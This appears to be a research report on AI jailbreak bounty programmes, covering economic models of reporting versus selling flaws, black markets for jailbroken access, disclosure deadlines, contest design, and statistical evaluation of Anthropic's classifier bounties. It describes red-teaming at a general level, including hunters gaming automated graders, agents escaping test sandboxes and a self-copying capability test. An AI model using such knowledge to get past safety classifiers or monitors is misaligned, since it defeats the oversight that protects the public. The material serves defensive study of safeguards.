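Even a valid report can help an attacker. The hunter may also sell the method to criminals, someone may leak it before the organiser fixes the flaw, or the search may teach people skills they later misuse. Levermore considered most of these dangers in a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, and thought a trial unlikely to cause a catastrophe because organisers could stop at the first sign of trouble. For permanent programmes, Levermore advised organisers to review the risks every year and stop if models became too dangerous for outsiders to test.

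### How a reward could do harm

A public bounty adds little to what criminals can already do, since they can attack any product on sale. It might still attract people who intend to attack, because it advertises a target and its safe harbour may give them a legal excuse for probing it. Private programmes that offer unreleased models or remove safeguards can give attackers access they don't already have, so these programmes depend on vetting.

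*Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a paper in the journal *Management Science*, describes the nearest recorded case, which comes from software. Uber paid $100,000 to a hacker who extorted it over a vulnerability, although its public bounty offered at most $10,000. The case shows that a hacker may demand far more than the posted reward, but not that the bounty attracted this hacker. Companies can limit the legal cover that a bounty program could give attackers by asking participants to identify themselves. Amazon requires participants to create accounts and include the account details in their test traffic, so anyone who probes without those details stands out.

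Rewards could also encourage people to learn skills that they later use in attacks. Alex Rice of HackerOne told Levermore that people very rarely learn ethical hacking and then turn to crime, and that criminal groups run their own training. Rice's company sells bounty programmes, so he had a reason to play down the risk, but he was also well placed to notice such cases. Levermore found both the concern and Rice's response plausible, and gave no example of a bounty hunter who had turned to crime.

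A more serious risk is that a dangerous method could leak. Hjalmar Wijk of ARC Evals (now METR), which tests models for dangerous capabilities, worried that hunters would share techniques for others to use. Rice replied that well-resourced attackers would find such methods anyway, and that a bounty makes it more likely that someone well-intentioned finds them first. Finding a method first helps much less if the company cannot fix the flaw quickly. Nobody appears to have publicly traced an attack to a jailbreak from a bounty or contest, though such a link would be hard to detect.

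An organiser that pays for evidence of dangerous capabilities also pays people to draw more capability out of a model. ARC Evals tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself inside a virtual environment. A careless bounty hunter might try something similar on the open internet, or test a model's phishing skills on real people. Levermore knew of no such accident, but wanted any bounty of this kind to involve professional evaluators.

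Levermore also feared that rewards would keep useful warnings out of public view. People who would have posted a jailbreak might instead send it privately to a company that never mentions it. Akash Wasil, whom Levermore consulted, argued that public testing of Sydney, Microsoft's erratic chatbot of early 2023, had done very little harm and had made policymakers interested in AI risks. Some evidence supports Levermore's fear, since OpenAI had not published the entries to its ChatGPT Feedback Contest when Levermore wrote. An organiser can reduce the problem by promising in advance to publish whatever is safe to release.

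### When hackers can choose sides

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models the choice between reporting a flaw and exploiting it. A company's system contains one flaw, and the company and a group of hackers all search for it. Each searcher's chance of finding it first is

own effort ÷ (everyone's effort + *d*)

where *d* measures how hard the flaw is to find. Each hacker would gain a known amount from misusing the flaw, and reports it if the reward is at least that large. The company repairs a reported flaw at once.

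With a $35,000 reward, hackers might divide as follows (the amounts are invented):

| Gain from misuse | Without a bounty | With a bounty |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | does not search | searches and reports |
| $20,000 | searches and attacks | searches and reports |
| $100,000 | searches and attacks | searches and attacks |

In this model, a bounty always makes misuse less likely. It persuades the middle group to report flaws instead of exploiting them, and it attracts new hunters who compete with the remaining attackers. Those attackers may still work harder, because the company relies partly on the hunters and searches less itself.

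For example, suppose the company puts in 40 units of effort, the middle group 20 and the committed attackers 20, and *d* is also 20. The chance of misuse is then 40%. After the company offers a bounty, it cuts its own effort to 30, the attackers raise theirs to 25 and new hunters add 5. The middle group still puts in 20 but now reports what it finds, so the chance of misuse falls to 25%.

The assumption of immediate repair matters most for AI. If a company cannot repair a jailbreak, a hunter's report does not stop an attacker from finding the same method, and each additional hunter who finds it could leak it. If a bounty leads 20 people to a method that still works, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 18%. The bounty could then increase total harm, especially if few attackers would have found the method on their own.

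The best reward depends on what the middle group could gain from misuse, because the company has to match it. But the company must pay the same amount to hunters who would have reported for much less. Suppose hunters who would accept $1,000 have a 40% chance of finding the flaw first, the middle group has a 10% chance, and an attack would cost the company $100,000. If the middle group could gain $20,000 from misuse, the company can choose between these rewards:

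- A $20,000 reward wins over both groups and costs 50% × $20,000 = $10,000 on average.
- A $1,000 reward wins over only the first group. It costs $400 on average, plus an expected loss of $10,000 from attacks, for a total of $10,400.

The higher reward is slightly cheaper. If the gain from misuse rose to $25,000, however, matching it would cost $12,500, and the company would do better to offer $1,000 and accept the risk of attack. A higher gain for attackers can therefore lead to a lower reward. (The example keeps everyone's chances fixed, whereas in the full model they change with the reward.)

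This choice can harm everyone else. If an attack would also do $100,000 of damage to the public, the $1,000 reward would cost society $20,400, much more than the $12,500 needed to win over both groups. The paper also concludes, more generally, that companies tend to offer too little because they ignore some of the benefits to others.

A bounty program can spend less on hunters who would accept small rewards by paying more for work that only skilled hunters can produce. Apple's bounty offers up to $1 million, but pays at most half the maximum for a basic demonstration instead of a working exploit. With AI, this approach could conflict with safety, since a complete working method is more dangerous if it leaks.

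### When nobody changes sides

*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* assumes that everyone's motives are fixed. Expert hunters can find severe flaws, non-experts look only for minor ones, and criminals exploit severe flaws for profit. A bounty cannot convert a criminal in this model, so it works by making the experts search harder and find more flaws first. If experts and criminals face the same search costs, the best bounty for a severe flaw is

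*b* = ½(*L* + *W* − *r*) − ½*c* × *N*(*N* − 1) ÷ (*mK*)

Here *L* is the company's loss from an attack, *W* the attacker's expected gain and *r* the value of recognition to the hunter. *N* is the total number of experts and criminals, *m* the number of criminals, *K* the chance that the product still has a severe flaw at release, and *c* the weight for search costs.

The best bounty rises by $500 for each extra $1,000 that criminals could gain, and falls by $500 for each extra $1,000 worth of recognition. In the model where hackers choose sides, the bounty must rise by the full $1,000 to win over someone who could gain another $1,000 from misuse. An organiser therefore needs some idea of whether its likely hunters would consider selling. If the criminals' advantage is too large, no bounty the company would want to pay gives the experts a chance of finding a flaw first.

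The formula also changes if AI tools help criminals and experts unequally. If the tools make searching easier for criminals than for experts, the best bounty rises. If they help both equally, both search faster but the balance between them stays much the same.

In a private programme, the best number of experts to invite is about half the number of criminals, such as five for ten criminals or 50 for 100. Inviting more would make each expert work less. To use this rule, a company has to know roughly how many criminals it faces, which an AI company would struggle to estimate.

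In the model, a bounty can also do harm, because a company that has one releases its product earlier, relying on outsiders to find some of the remaining flaws. If the chance of a severe flaw at release rises from 20% to 30%, while the criminals' chance of finding it first falls from 50% to 40%, the overall chance of an attack rises from 10% to 12%. The company may still make more money by selling sooner. The researchers warn that companies may not behave this way in practice, particularly if they are slow to process reports and repair flaws. The model also leaves out users' losses, so its finding that bounties raise profits does not show that they reduce total harm.

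### Report for $35,000 or sell for more

Take a hunter who has found a universal jailbreak and can report it for $35,000, the maximum in Anthropic's current programme, or sell it to a criminal for a hypothetical $60,000. If the authorities catch a seller, the hunter loses the money and suffers a further $190,000 in legal costs and lost earnings. Considering only the money, the hunter should report if

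*R* > (1 − *q*) × *S* − *q* × *F*

where *R* is the reward, *S* the sale price, *F* the cost of punishment and *q* the chance of being caught. With these figures, reporting pays better once the chance of being caught exceeds 10%. At 5%, selling is worth $47,500, so Anthropic would have to raise its reward by $12,500 to compete.

The choice between selling a flaw and reporting it depends partly on how likely the hunter thinks each side is to pay. If half of all buyers cheat, a sale is worth at most $30,000, even with no risk of punishment, and reporting is worth more. But if the hunter sees only an 80% chance that Anthropic will accept the report and pay in full, reporting is worth $28,000, which is less than that maximum. A company that judges reports fairly and pays reliably can therefore compete with criminals without offering more money.

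Many hunters would never sell to a criminal, but others could sell a method and then report it as well. To discourage this, an organiser could hold back part of the reward for several months and pay it only if the method has not appeared elsewhere. However, an honest hunter would lose that part if the method appeared because somebody else had found it independently.

### Is there a market for jailbreaks?

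Software hackers can sell exploits to brokers who specialise in them. Criminals also pay for jailbreaks, but mostly as part of a service. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a market of jailbroken chatbots, prompt packs, stolen accounts and private support channels, often sold by subscription. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reports that one service resold jailbroken access to Grok on the open web at five price levels. Mascellino's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (2026) reports that another seller built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models.

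Group-IB reports prices of $50 to $200 a month for jailbreak services and similar tools, while SC Media UK's *Jailbroken AI Tools sold on BreachForums* reports asking prices of up to $5,000 for jailbroken versions of popular models. Rapid7 cautions that prices in this market are volatile and only indicative. At $100 a month, a seller with 100 subscribers would take six months to earn $60,000, before costs. Few jailbreaks seem to last that long. Claremont Graduate University (2025) warns that the "guaranteed" jailbreak prompts on sale become useless within days to weeks as companies block them.

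Buyers also have cheaper alternatives. They can use stolen accounts, free jailbreaks or models without safeguards, such as the subscription service described in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026). Buyers also risk losing their money. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes several people who tried to buy access to a criminal chatbot from one seller and got nothing.

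The cost of finding a new jailbreak should also limit its price. FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. A capable buyer has little reason to pay thousands of dollars for a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. A jailbreak of one of the other two could be worth far more, because the buyer might be unable to find one.

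There is therefore a market for jailbroken access, but individual jailbreak methods have no established price, unlike software exploits. Most of this evidence comes from security companies, which have a commercial interest in publicizing such threats. It mainly concerns fraud and hacking tools, and includes no sale of a universal jailbreak for biological weapons.

A jailbreak can cost an AI company much more than a criminal would pay for it. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to comply with a US government directive. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that the government believed it had learned of a bypass method. Losses on that scale could justify a reward well above any black-market price.

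### Publishing for fame

The main alternative to claiming a bounty for an ordinary jailbreak is posting it publicly for free. Posting needs no buyer and usually carries less legal risk than selling to a criminal.

Criminals give jailbreaks away too. According to ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), a member of a criminal forum claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions on hacking topics the day after its release, and shared a demonstration and the complete jailbreak file. Another forum user said that cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale through Telegram. Free copies lower the price of similar jailbreaks, so making jailbreaks public reduces the temptation to sell them.

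The company also learns about the flaw from a public post at the same time as attackers do, whereas a secret sale gives one buyer a method that may keep working for months. A post may therefore be safer if the company can block the method within a day, but publishing a biological jailbreak that takes months to repair could be disastrous.

An organiser can offer public credit to hunters who might otherwise publish a flaw for fame. It could name the hunter immediately, describe the type of flaw in general terms and release the details after the repair. Since recognition can replace part of the bounty, this could cost less than paying for permanent silence.

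### How AI makes secrets shorter-lived

A flaw is worth keeping secret only until someone else finds it. If a flaw earns its holder $2,000 a month and has a 2% chance each month of becoming useless, it is worth about $100,000. If AI tools make rediscovery easier and the monthly chance rises to 20%, its value falls to about $10,000. The holder would make more by keeping the flaw than by accepting a $35,000 reward in the first case, but much less in the second.

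Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic is seeing the same software flaws rediscovered more often as its models improve. Its earlier policy, like many others, was based on the assumption that "independent rediscovery of the same bug was unlikely". The company will normally publish critical and high-severity flaws that it reports from 1 January 2027 after 30 days instead of 90, and others after 45 days.

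If attackers have a 20% chance of finding a flaw each month, they have a 49% chance of finding it within 90 days. Cutting the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 therefore helps a great deal if it leads to a faster repair. If the repair still takes 90 days, publishing the flaw on day 30 gives attackers two months to use it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension when the software's maintainers are making progress, and normally holds back full technical details for 30 days after a repair.

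Finding flaws is now much faster than repairing them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for 629, or 12%, according to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Some of those reports were probably recent, so the share will rise, but the secrecy period for many flaws may end before anyone has acted on them.

Other evidence that flaws are easy to rediscover is less direct. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* says that the company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models. Reproducing a finding is easier than making it, though, because the searcher may already know where to look. A contributor to a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) suggested that AI services might train on what people type about unpublished flaws and so help other users find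 them. The contributor did not show that this had happened, but asked whether short periods of secrecy would reduce the risk.

Anthropic's new deadlines do not cover jailbreaks, and it is unclear how often different people find the same one. In Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contest, most groups of near-identical attacks each came from one person reusing their own work, but the grouping may have missed reworded versions of the same idea. FAR.AI's results suggest that the rate of rediscovery varies by model, since many people can afford a search when it costs under $300.

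When other people can more easily find the same jailbreak, hunters have a reason to report it quickly instead of holding out for a higher price. There is also less reason to keep it secret for years. But some jailbreaks may take as long to fix as flaws in internet protocols and critical infrastructure, for which Anthropic expects to negotiate longer deadlines. A fixed 30-day deadline would be risky for those jailbreaks.

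### Safer tests and what they cost

An organiser can ask hunters to extract harmless information instead of dangerous information. It might train a filter to block questions about cheesemaking and pay hunters who get a full recipe past it. No one obtains anything dangerous, and anybody can check the answer. But companies train their models specifically to refuse questions about weapons, so a method that works for cheesemaking may fail for pathogens, or the other way round. Vetted staff could try the winning methods on the real questions, though any method that worked would need the same protection as other dangerous jailbreaks.

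Another precaution is to let the public attack only models with their safeguards in place, as Gray Swan does. These tests remain mostly realistic for ordinary misuse, because outside attackers usually face the same safeguards, but they reveal less about what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model. A successful attack can also still be harmful, because the hunter may receive the information the safeguards protect.

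Levermore suggests a secure room at the company's offices for tests that need deeper access. Hunters could examine a model's inner workings there but could not copy them. This protects the model better than remote access, but it excludes people who cannot travel and leaves little time for slow, exploratory work.

Dziemian and colleagues used simulated environments, where an AI agent could leak a file or ignore an urgent email without hurting real people. They built imitation booking systems and content moderation pages, copied public code projects, and sometimes used a language model to make up the responses of an agent's tools.

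These simulations made some things easier than in real life. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would have to discover such details. The researchers therefore treat their results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as a measure of how often real attacks succeed. Participants had only one turn, so a patient attacker who could adapt to the agent's responses over several turns might do better.

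A simulation must also keep the agent from escaping. Kahn says that Gray Swan and outside testers try to break out of its environments before a contest, and that the company monitors agents for signs that they have escaped. Its rules require a human participant to direct each AI agent being tested. Anyone caught ignoring an agent that misbehaves is barred from that contest and future ones.

With human supervision, someone is more likely to stop an agent before it does damage, but real attackers can leave their tools running all night. If an automated attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a person who supervises 200 attempts has a 2% chance of seeing it work. A supervised contest will therefore miss some attacks that are practical only at scale. The rule also depends on Gray Swan noticing when a participant stops paying attention.

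After a contest, the organiser must decide who may see the successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues published their test environment but only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model and failed on every closed model. They gave each partner company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the complete data to the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI. Other researchers can ask for a model to be tested against the full set of 2,679 attacks the team selected from the contest.

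This arrangement withholds the most useful attacks from the public, but the published ones make up less than 4% of the selected set and are the least informative about the strongest models. Independent researchers cannot fully check the findings or use the best attacks to develop defences. An organiser could release more once the companies have repaired or retired the models, but it would first have to test the attacks on current models from every company, because many attacks that beat one model in this contest also worked on others.

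## Judging whether a programme worked

Organisers often judge a programme by how many reports it receives, but that number depends on much more than how many flaws there are. The number of finds is

hours of searching × finds per hour

The number of finds depends on the hours spent searching and the hunters' skill as well as on how many flaws remain, and higher pay attracts more hours of searching. Suppose 20 hunters each spend 50 hours on a product and make one find every 25 hours, or 40 finds in total. The company then repairs half the flaws, so each find takes 50 hours. It also triples its reward, which attracts 60 hunters for 50 hours each. They make 60 finds, half as many again as before, although the product has half as many flaws.

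A count of zero is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic has published unusually full results for two tests of its Constitutional Classifiers. Hunters found no universal jailbreak in the first test and one in the second.

### The 2024 bounty

The first test was an invitation-only bounty on a prototype. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, choosing them mostly by having one of its models score their applications for effort, skill and ethics. The researchers counted 183 participants as active, meaning those who made at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times.

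Hunters had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Hunters could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered. For most of the programme, they learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once.

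Anthropic received 113 reports. The researchers removed those that were invalid, off topic or superseded, which left 85. None contained answers to all ten questions, but nine contained answers to more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as a model without safeguards would give, no report contained answers to more than five. The best hunter answered six questions by that standard across all their reports.

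Anthropic paid out $95,000 in all. Almost $3,000 of this was for answering a survey about working hours, and the rest went mostly or entirely to partial successes.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which let a little more text through after a filter had flagged an answer. They did not count it because the classifiers had worked. That distinction would not matter to an attacker, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it recognised jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities. Under that rule, the bounty's result might have been one universal jailbreak instead of none.

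The effort spent is also uncertain. The researchers estimated it from usage logs, which they calibrated against the hours 69 participants reported. Their average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which they cautiously summarise as over 3,000. Participants may have overstated their hours, which would make the estimate too high.

### The February 2025 demo

Anthropic's second test, which was open to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, had eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), all 339 had got past the first question, so the figure seems to leave out anyone who failed it.

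Four participants, one of them a team of two, passed all eight levels. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak. It called another's jailbreak borderline, partly because that participant had to supply parts of the last answer. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

Anthropic had promised $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It also gave prizes to the other two successful participants, bringing the total to $55,000. That is about $15 per hour worked, counting all participants. The 2024 bounty paid about $20 per hour, if the average estimate of 4,720 hours for that programme is right.

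It is tempting to conclude that the public succeeded where invited experts had failed. But almost everything else about the tests also differed:

| | 2024 bounty | 2025 demo |
|---|---|---|
| System | Prototype that would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Different classifiers, trained on chemical weapons |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Access | By invitation, for about two months | Public, for one week |
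| Feedback | Usually one resubmission per report | Repeated use of an automated grader |
| Prize | Up to $15,000 per report, with payment for partial success | None at first, then $10,000 and $20,000 for the first to succeed |

Feedback from grading may have mattered a lot. In the demo, hunters needed at least 40 rounds of grading to pass the sixth question, and those who had passed seven needed at least three more hours to pass the eighth. Someone who used the same method but could resubmit only once might well have failed. A real attacker would get even less feedback, because the only way to check an answer about a weapon is to try to follow it.

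### What finding nothing rules out

If finds arrive at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of finding nothing in *T* hours is

*e*^(−*λT*)

The chance of finding no flaws in *T* hours of searching falls to 5% when the average rate of finds per hour, *λ*, is about 3 ÷ *T*. A search of 3,000 hours without a find therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, any rate higher than about one per 1,000 hours. The true rate could still be one per 1,100 hours or one per million hours.

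The demo produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, which is also too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% interval runs from about one per 660 hours to one per 146,000. If the rate in the 2024 bounty had been one per 3,700 hours, hunters would have had a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours, so the two results are compatible with equally strong safeguards.

A constant rate also describes this kind of search poorly. The four people who passed every level of the demo each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Their time was only about 5% of the total effort on the demo. In the 2024 bounty, 183 people spent 3,000 hours, or about 16 hours each, and even the higher estimate gives only 26. If a universal jailbreak takes one person 50 hours to develop, 200 people who each give up after 15 hours will find nothing in 3,000 hours, while 60 people who each continue for 50 might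 find several. Organisers should therefore publish how many people searched for a long time as well as the total hours.

### Did money produce the successes?

Anthropic announced prizes on 5 February, the third day of its demo. Four people passed every level, all on the sixth and seventh days. The prizes could have led to these successes by attracting better hunters or persuading people to keep working.

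But we would expect the same timing without any prize. A hunter who started on the first day and worked six hours a day would reach 33 hours on the sixth day. Participants kept learning, and Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week, so what they learned on Monday still worked on Saturday. They also had to pass the levels in order, so full passes could only come late.

The prizes opened to everyone on the same day, so there was no group without prizes for comparison. Daily figures for new participants and hours worked would help, since a jump on 5 February among people who had already started would suggest that the money mattered. Even then, publicity from the announcement might have drawn people in for other reasons.

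### Errors in the grading

An automated grader determined who passed each level of the demo by comparing answers with those of a model without safeguards. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic later calculated that a corrected grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. Most people ran the grader again when it refused, and Anthropic regraded the work of the two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth. These errors therefore probably had little effect on the number of winners.

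The 0.26% figure does not measure how often an answer that passed was dangerous. In the 2024 bounty, the best-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading. Hunters asked innocent-sounding versions of the questions or got very long answers, which mentioned enough of the expected terms to pass without giving usable instructions. Sharma and colleagues concluded that people had attacked the weakest part of the system, the evaluation.

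The pass mark also affected how good the jailbreaks looked. Across the demo's eight questions, passing answers scored only about 11% more than they needed to, and about 69% as much as an unguarded model's answers. Anthropic thinks this is largely because hunters moved on once they passed. The scores therefore reflect the pass mark more than how much information the hunters' methods could have extracted.

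Even people who see the same outputs may disagree about what counts as a flaw. In June 2026 a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the examples had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Judges from outside the company could settle such disputes more credibly, provided they can see the full record.

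### Later results from Anthropic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later bounty campaigns, each against a different version of the safeguards. The paper classes a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last column shows the number of jailbreaks that got answers to all eight.

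| Safeguard | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 queries | All eight answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The researchers compare flaws found per query because the amount of testing varied so much, and this is clearly better than comparing totals. They also left out people whose queries the filters rarely blocked, since some may have been using the free access for other work. But some queries take much less effort than others. Somebody who runs thousands of automated variations lowers the number of flaws found per query, even though the safeguards are no stronger.

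The differences at the bottom of the table could also be due to chance. If the final version had been as weak as the first, hunters would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* emphasises that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours. By the calculation above, this result rules out only rates above about one per 580 hours, a weaker limit than the 2024 bounty gave.

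Anthropic also changed the programme between campaigns. For the last two versions, it replaced four of the eight questions, showed hunters example questions with their grading criteria, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. It paid more for universal jailbreaks than for narrower ones, with a bonus for detailed answers. Most of these changes should have made serious finds more likely, so the low rates are somewhat more impressive than they look. But the new questions may have been easier or harder than the old ones. In the 2024 bounty, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and four on the hardest.

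A bounty can miss jailbreaks that other people find. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's automated tester, Anvil, later found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 comparisons on biology safeguards, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

### Estimating what remains from duplicates

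Duplicate reports are a nuisance in triage, but they help estimate how many flaws nobody has reported. Biologists use the same idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose two groups of hunters test the same model separately. The first finds 40 flaws and the second finds 30, of which 12 are the same. The second group has found 12 of the first group's 40, or 30%. If it has also found 30% of all the flaws, there must be 100 in total:

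40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the groups have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 42 still to be found. The estimated total is sensitive to chance, since it would have been 150 with an overlap of 8 and 75 with an overlap of 16.

The calculation assumes that each group is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the other group found it. This assumption fails if both groups are paid for the same kinds of flaw, read the same published examples and start with the same methods. They will then search the same places, and their findings will overlap more than chance would predict, making the estimate too low.

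Suppose a model has 50 obvious, well-paid flaws and 150 obscure ones, and two groups search it separately. Each group has a 60% chance of finding each obvious flaw and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. Each would find about 45 flaws, with 19 or 20 in common. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of 104. Together the groups would have found about 71, so the organiser would think that about 33 remained when the true number was about 130. If the rules pay nothing for some kind of flaw and nobody looks for it, the estimate leaves that kind out.

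Estimates based on the overlap between groups' findings can also put the number of remaining flaws too high. Groups that specialise in different kinds of attack will find few of the same flaws, even if together they have found almost everything. Hunters in an ordinary bounty may not report a flaw they suspect is a duplicate, which also makes the overlap look too small. An organiser who wants a usable estimate should keep the groups apart, pay each for everything it finds and give them different starting points.

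With AI models, the organiser must first decide when two jailbreaks count as the same flaw. If every rewording is a separate flaw, the overlap between two groups' findings shrinks towards zero and the estimated total grows without limit. Treating all role-play attacks as one flaw may make it appear that the groups have found every flaw. The organiser could try several definitions and publish the range of estimates.

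### More useful measures

Cost per repaired flaw is a better measure of what an organiser gets for its money than cost per report. The cost should include triage and engineering time as well as rewards. A programme that spends $100,000, receives 200 reports and repairs ten flaws pays $10,000 per repaired flaw, while one that spends the same, receives 30 reports and repairs 20 flaws pays $5,000.

A fix for a jailbreak should count only if it also stops close variants and does not make the model refuse too many harmless requests. Anthropic tested this with about 16,000 prompts from the 2024 bounty. It used a language model to generate variations on attacks from the first half of the bounty, trained a filter on them, and tried the filter on attacks from the second half. The success rate of those later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of questions wrongly blocked in one set of biology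 problems rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. This approach measures how much a report helps against attacks that nobody has yet submitted, which is most of the report's value to the company.

**Time to repair** matters because a known flaw remains dangerous until the company fixes it. Anthropic estimates that it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, whereas a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months. An organiser should publish the average repair time and the share of flaws still open after 30 and 90 days. If a company repairs nine flaws in ten days each and leaves a tenth open for a year, the average for repaired flaws is still ten days.

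**The share of new flaw types** helps to distinguish new discoveries from repeats of the same flaw. Gray Swan's contests allowed participants to reuse a template, for example, but hundreds of successes with the same template would add only one type. The organiser has to settle its list of types before the programme starts, or staff will be tempted to add categories to make the results look better.

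**Hours per find at constant pay** comes closest of these measures to showing how strong the safeguards are. Pay has to stay constant because a higher reward may attract better hunters, who need fewer hours. Anthropic calculated that $26,000, the highest reward in its May 2025 bounty, comes to $520 an hour for a jailbreak that takes a skilled hunter 50 hours. Only hunters who succeed earn that rate, so the average hunter earns much less.

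The flaws people find also differ in importance. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It rates each jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily attackers could obtain it. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so one critical jailbreak could outweigh dozens of minor ones.

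Such ratings can change even if the model does not. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. In December 2021, before other tools could detect the vulnerability, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now rate zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. An organiser comparing two years should rate both years' finds against the same set of existing tools.

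Another approach is to rerun old jailbreaks on each new model, so that the results don't depend on current pay or effort. 0DIN, a platform that pays hunters for AI flaws, did this with its collection. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished. Companies also train their models to resist known attacks, so a model's resistance to old jailbreaks may overstate its resistance to new ones.

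An organiser can also use a bounty to test its other defences. Anthropic runs its monitoring software on bounty traffic to see whether it detects people who get past the filters. If hunters make 20 successful attacks and the monitoring catches 15, the company gets an idea of how well it would catch real attackers, even if it already knew every method the hunters used.

Anthropic also said it would track the number of active hunters and look for evidence that universal jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere than its bounty paid. Both are signs of whether the programme can still attract reports, which matters because a fall in finds is reassuring only if capable people are still looking.

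### A randomised test of pay or anonymity

None of these measures shows what would have happened under different rules. To find out, an organiser could offer different terms to randomly chosen people at the same time. For example, it could group 2,000 potential hunters by past results and, within each group, randomly offer each person either $10,000 or $30,000 for a particular kind of jailbreak.

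The organiser should randomly assign people to reward levels before sending invitations and track everyone invited, including those who never start. If a higher reward attracts 150 hunters instead of 100, and each finds as much as before, the total number of finds rises by half, but a comparison of finds per participant would show no effect.

Both groups should attack the same unchanged model, with the same questions and feedback, and the judges should not know which group a report came from. The organiser should check for duplicates only within each group. Otherwise a report from the $30,000 group could cause an equally good one from the other group to be rejected as a duplicate.

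The largest practical problem is that hunters can share finds between groups. Someone in the $10,000 group could pass a jailbreak to a friend in the higher-paying group and split the extra $20,000. Complete logs of each hunter's attempts would make this easier to detect. The organiser could instead choose at random which months pay the higher rate, but hunters might then hold their finds until a month with the higher rate. The organiser should also tell participants that it assigns reward rates at random, since people who discover this by accident may feel cheated and leave.

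The organiser could also test anonymity by holding a second random draw among the same people to decide when each must prove their identity. The organiser would mainly measure how many people start, what kinds of flaws they report and how many break the rules. Postponing identity checks would not be safe for work on biological weapons, so this test would need harmless targets.

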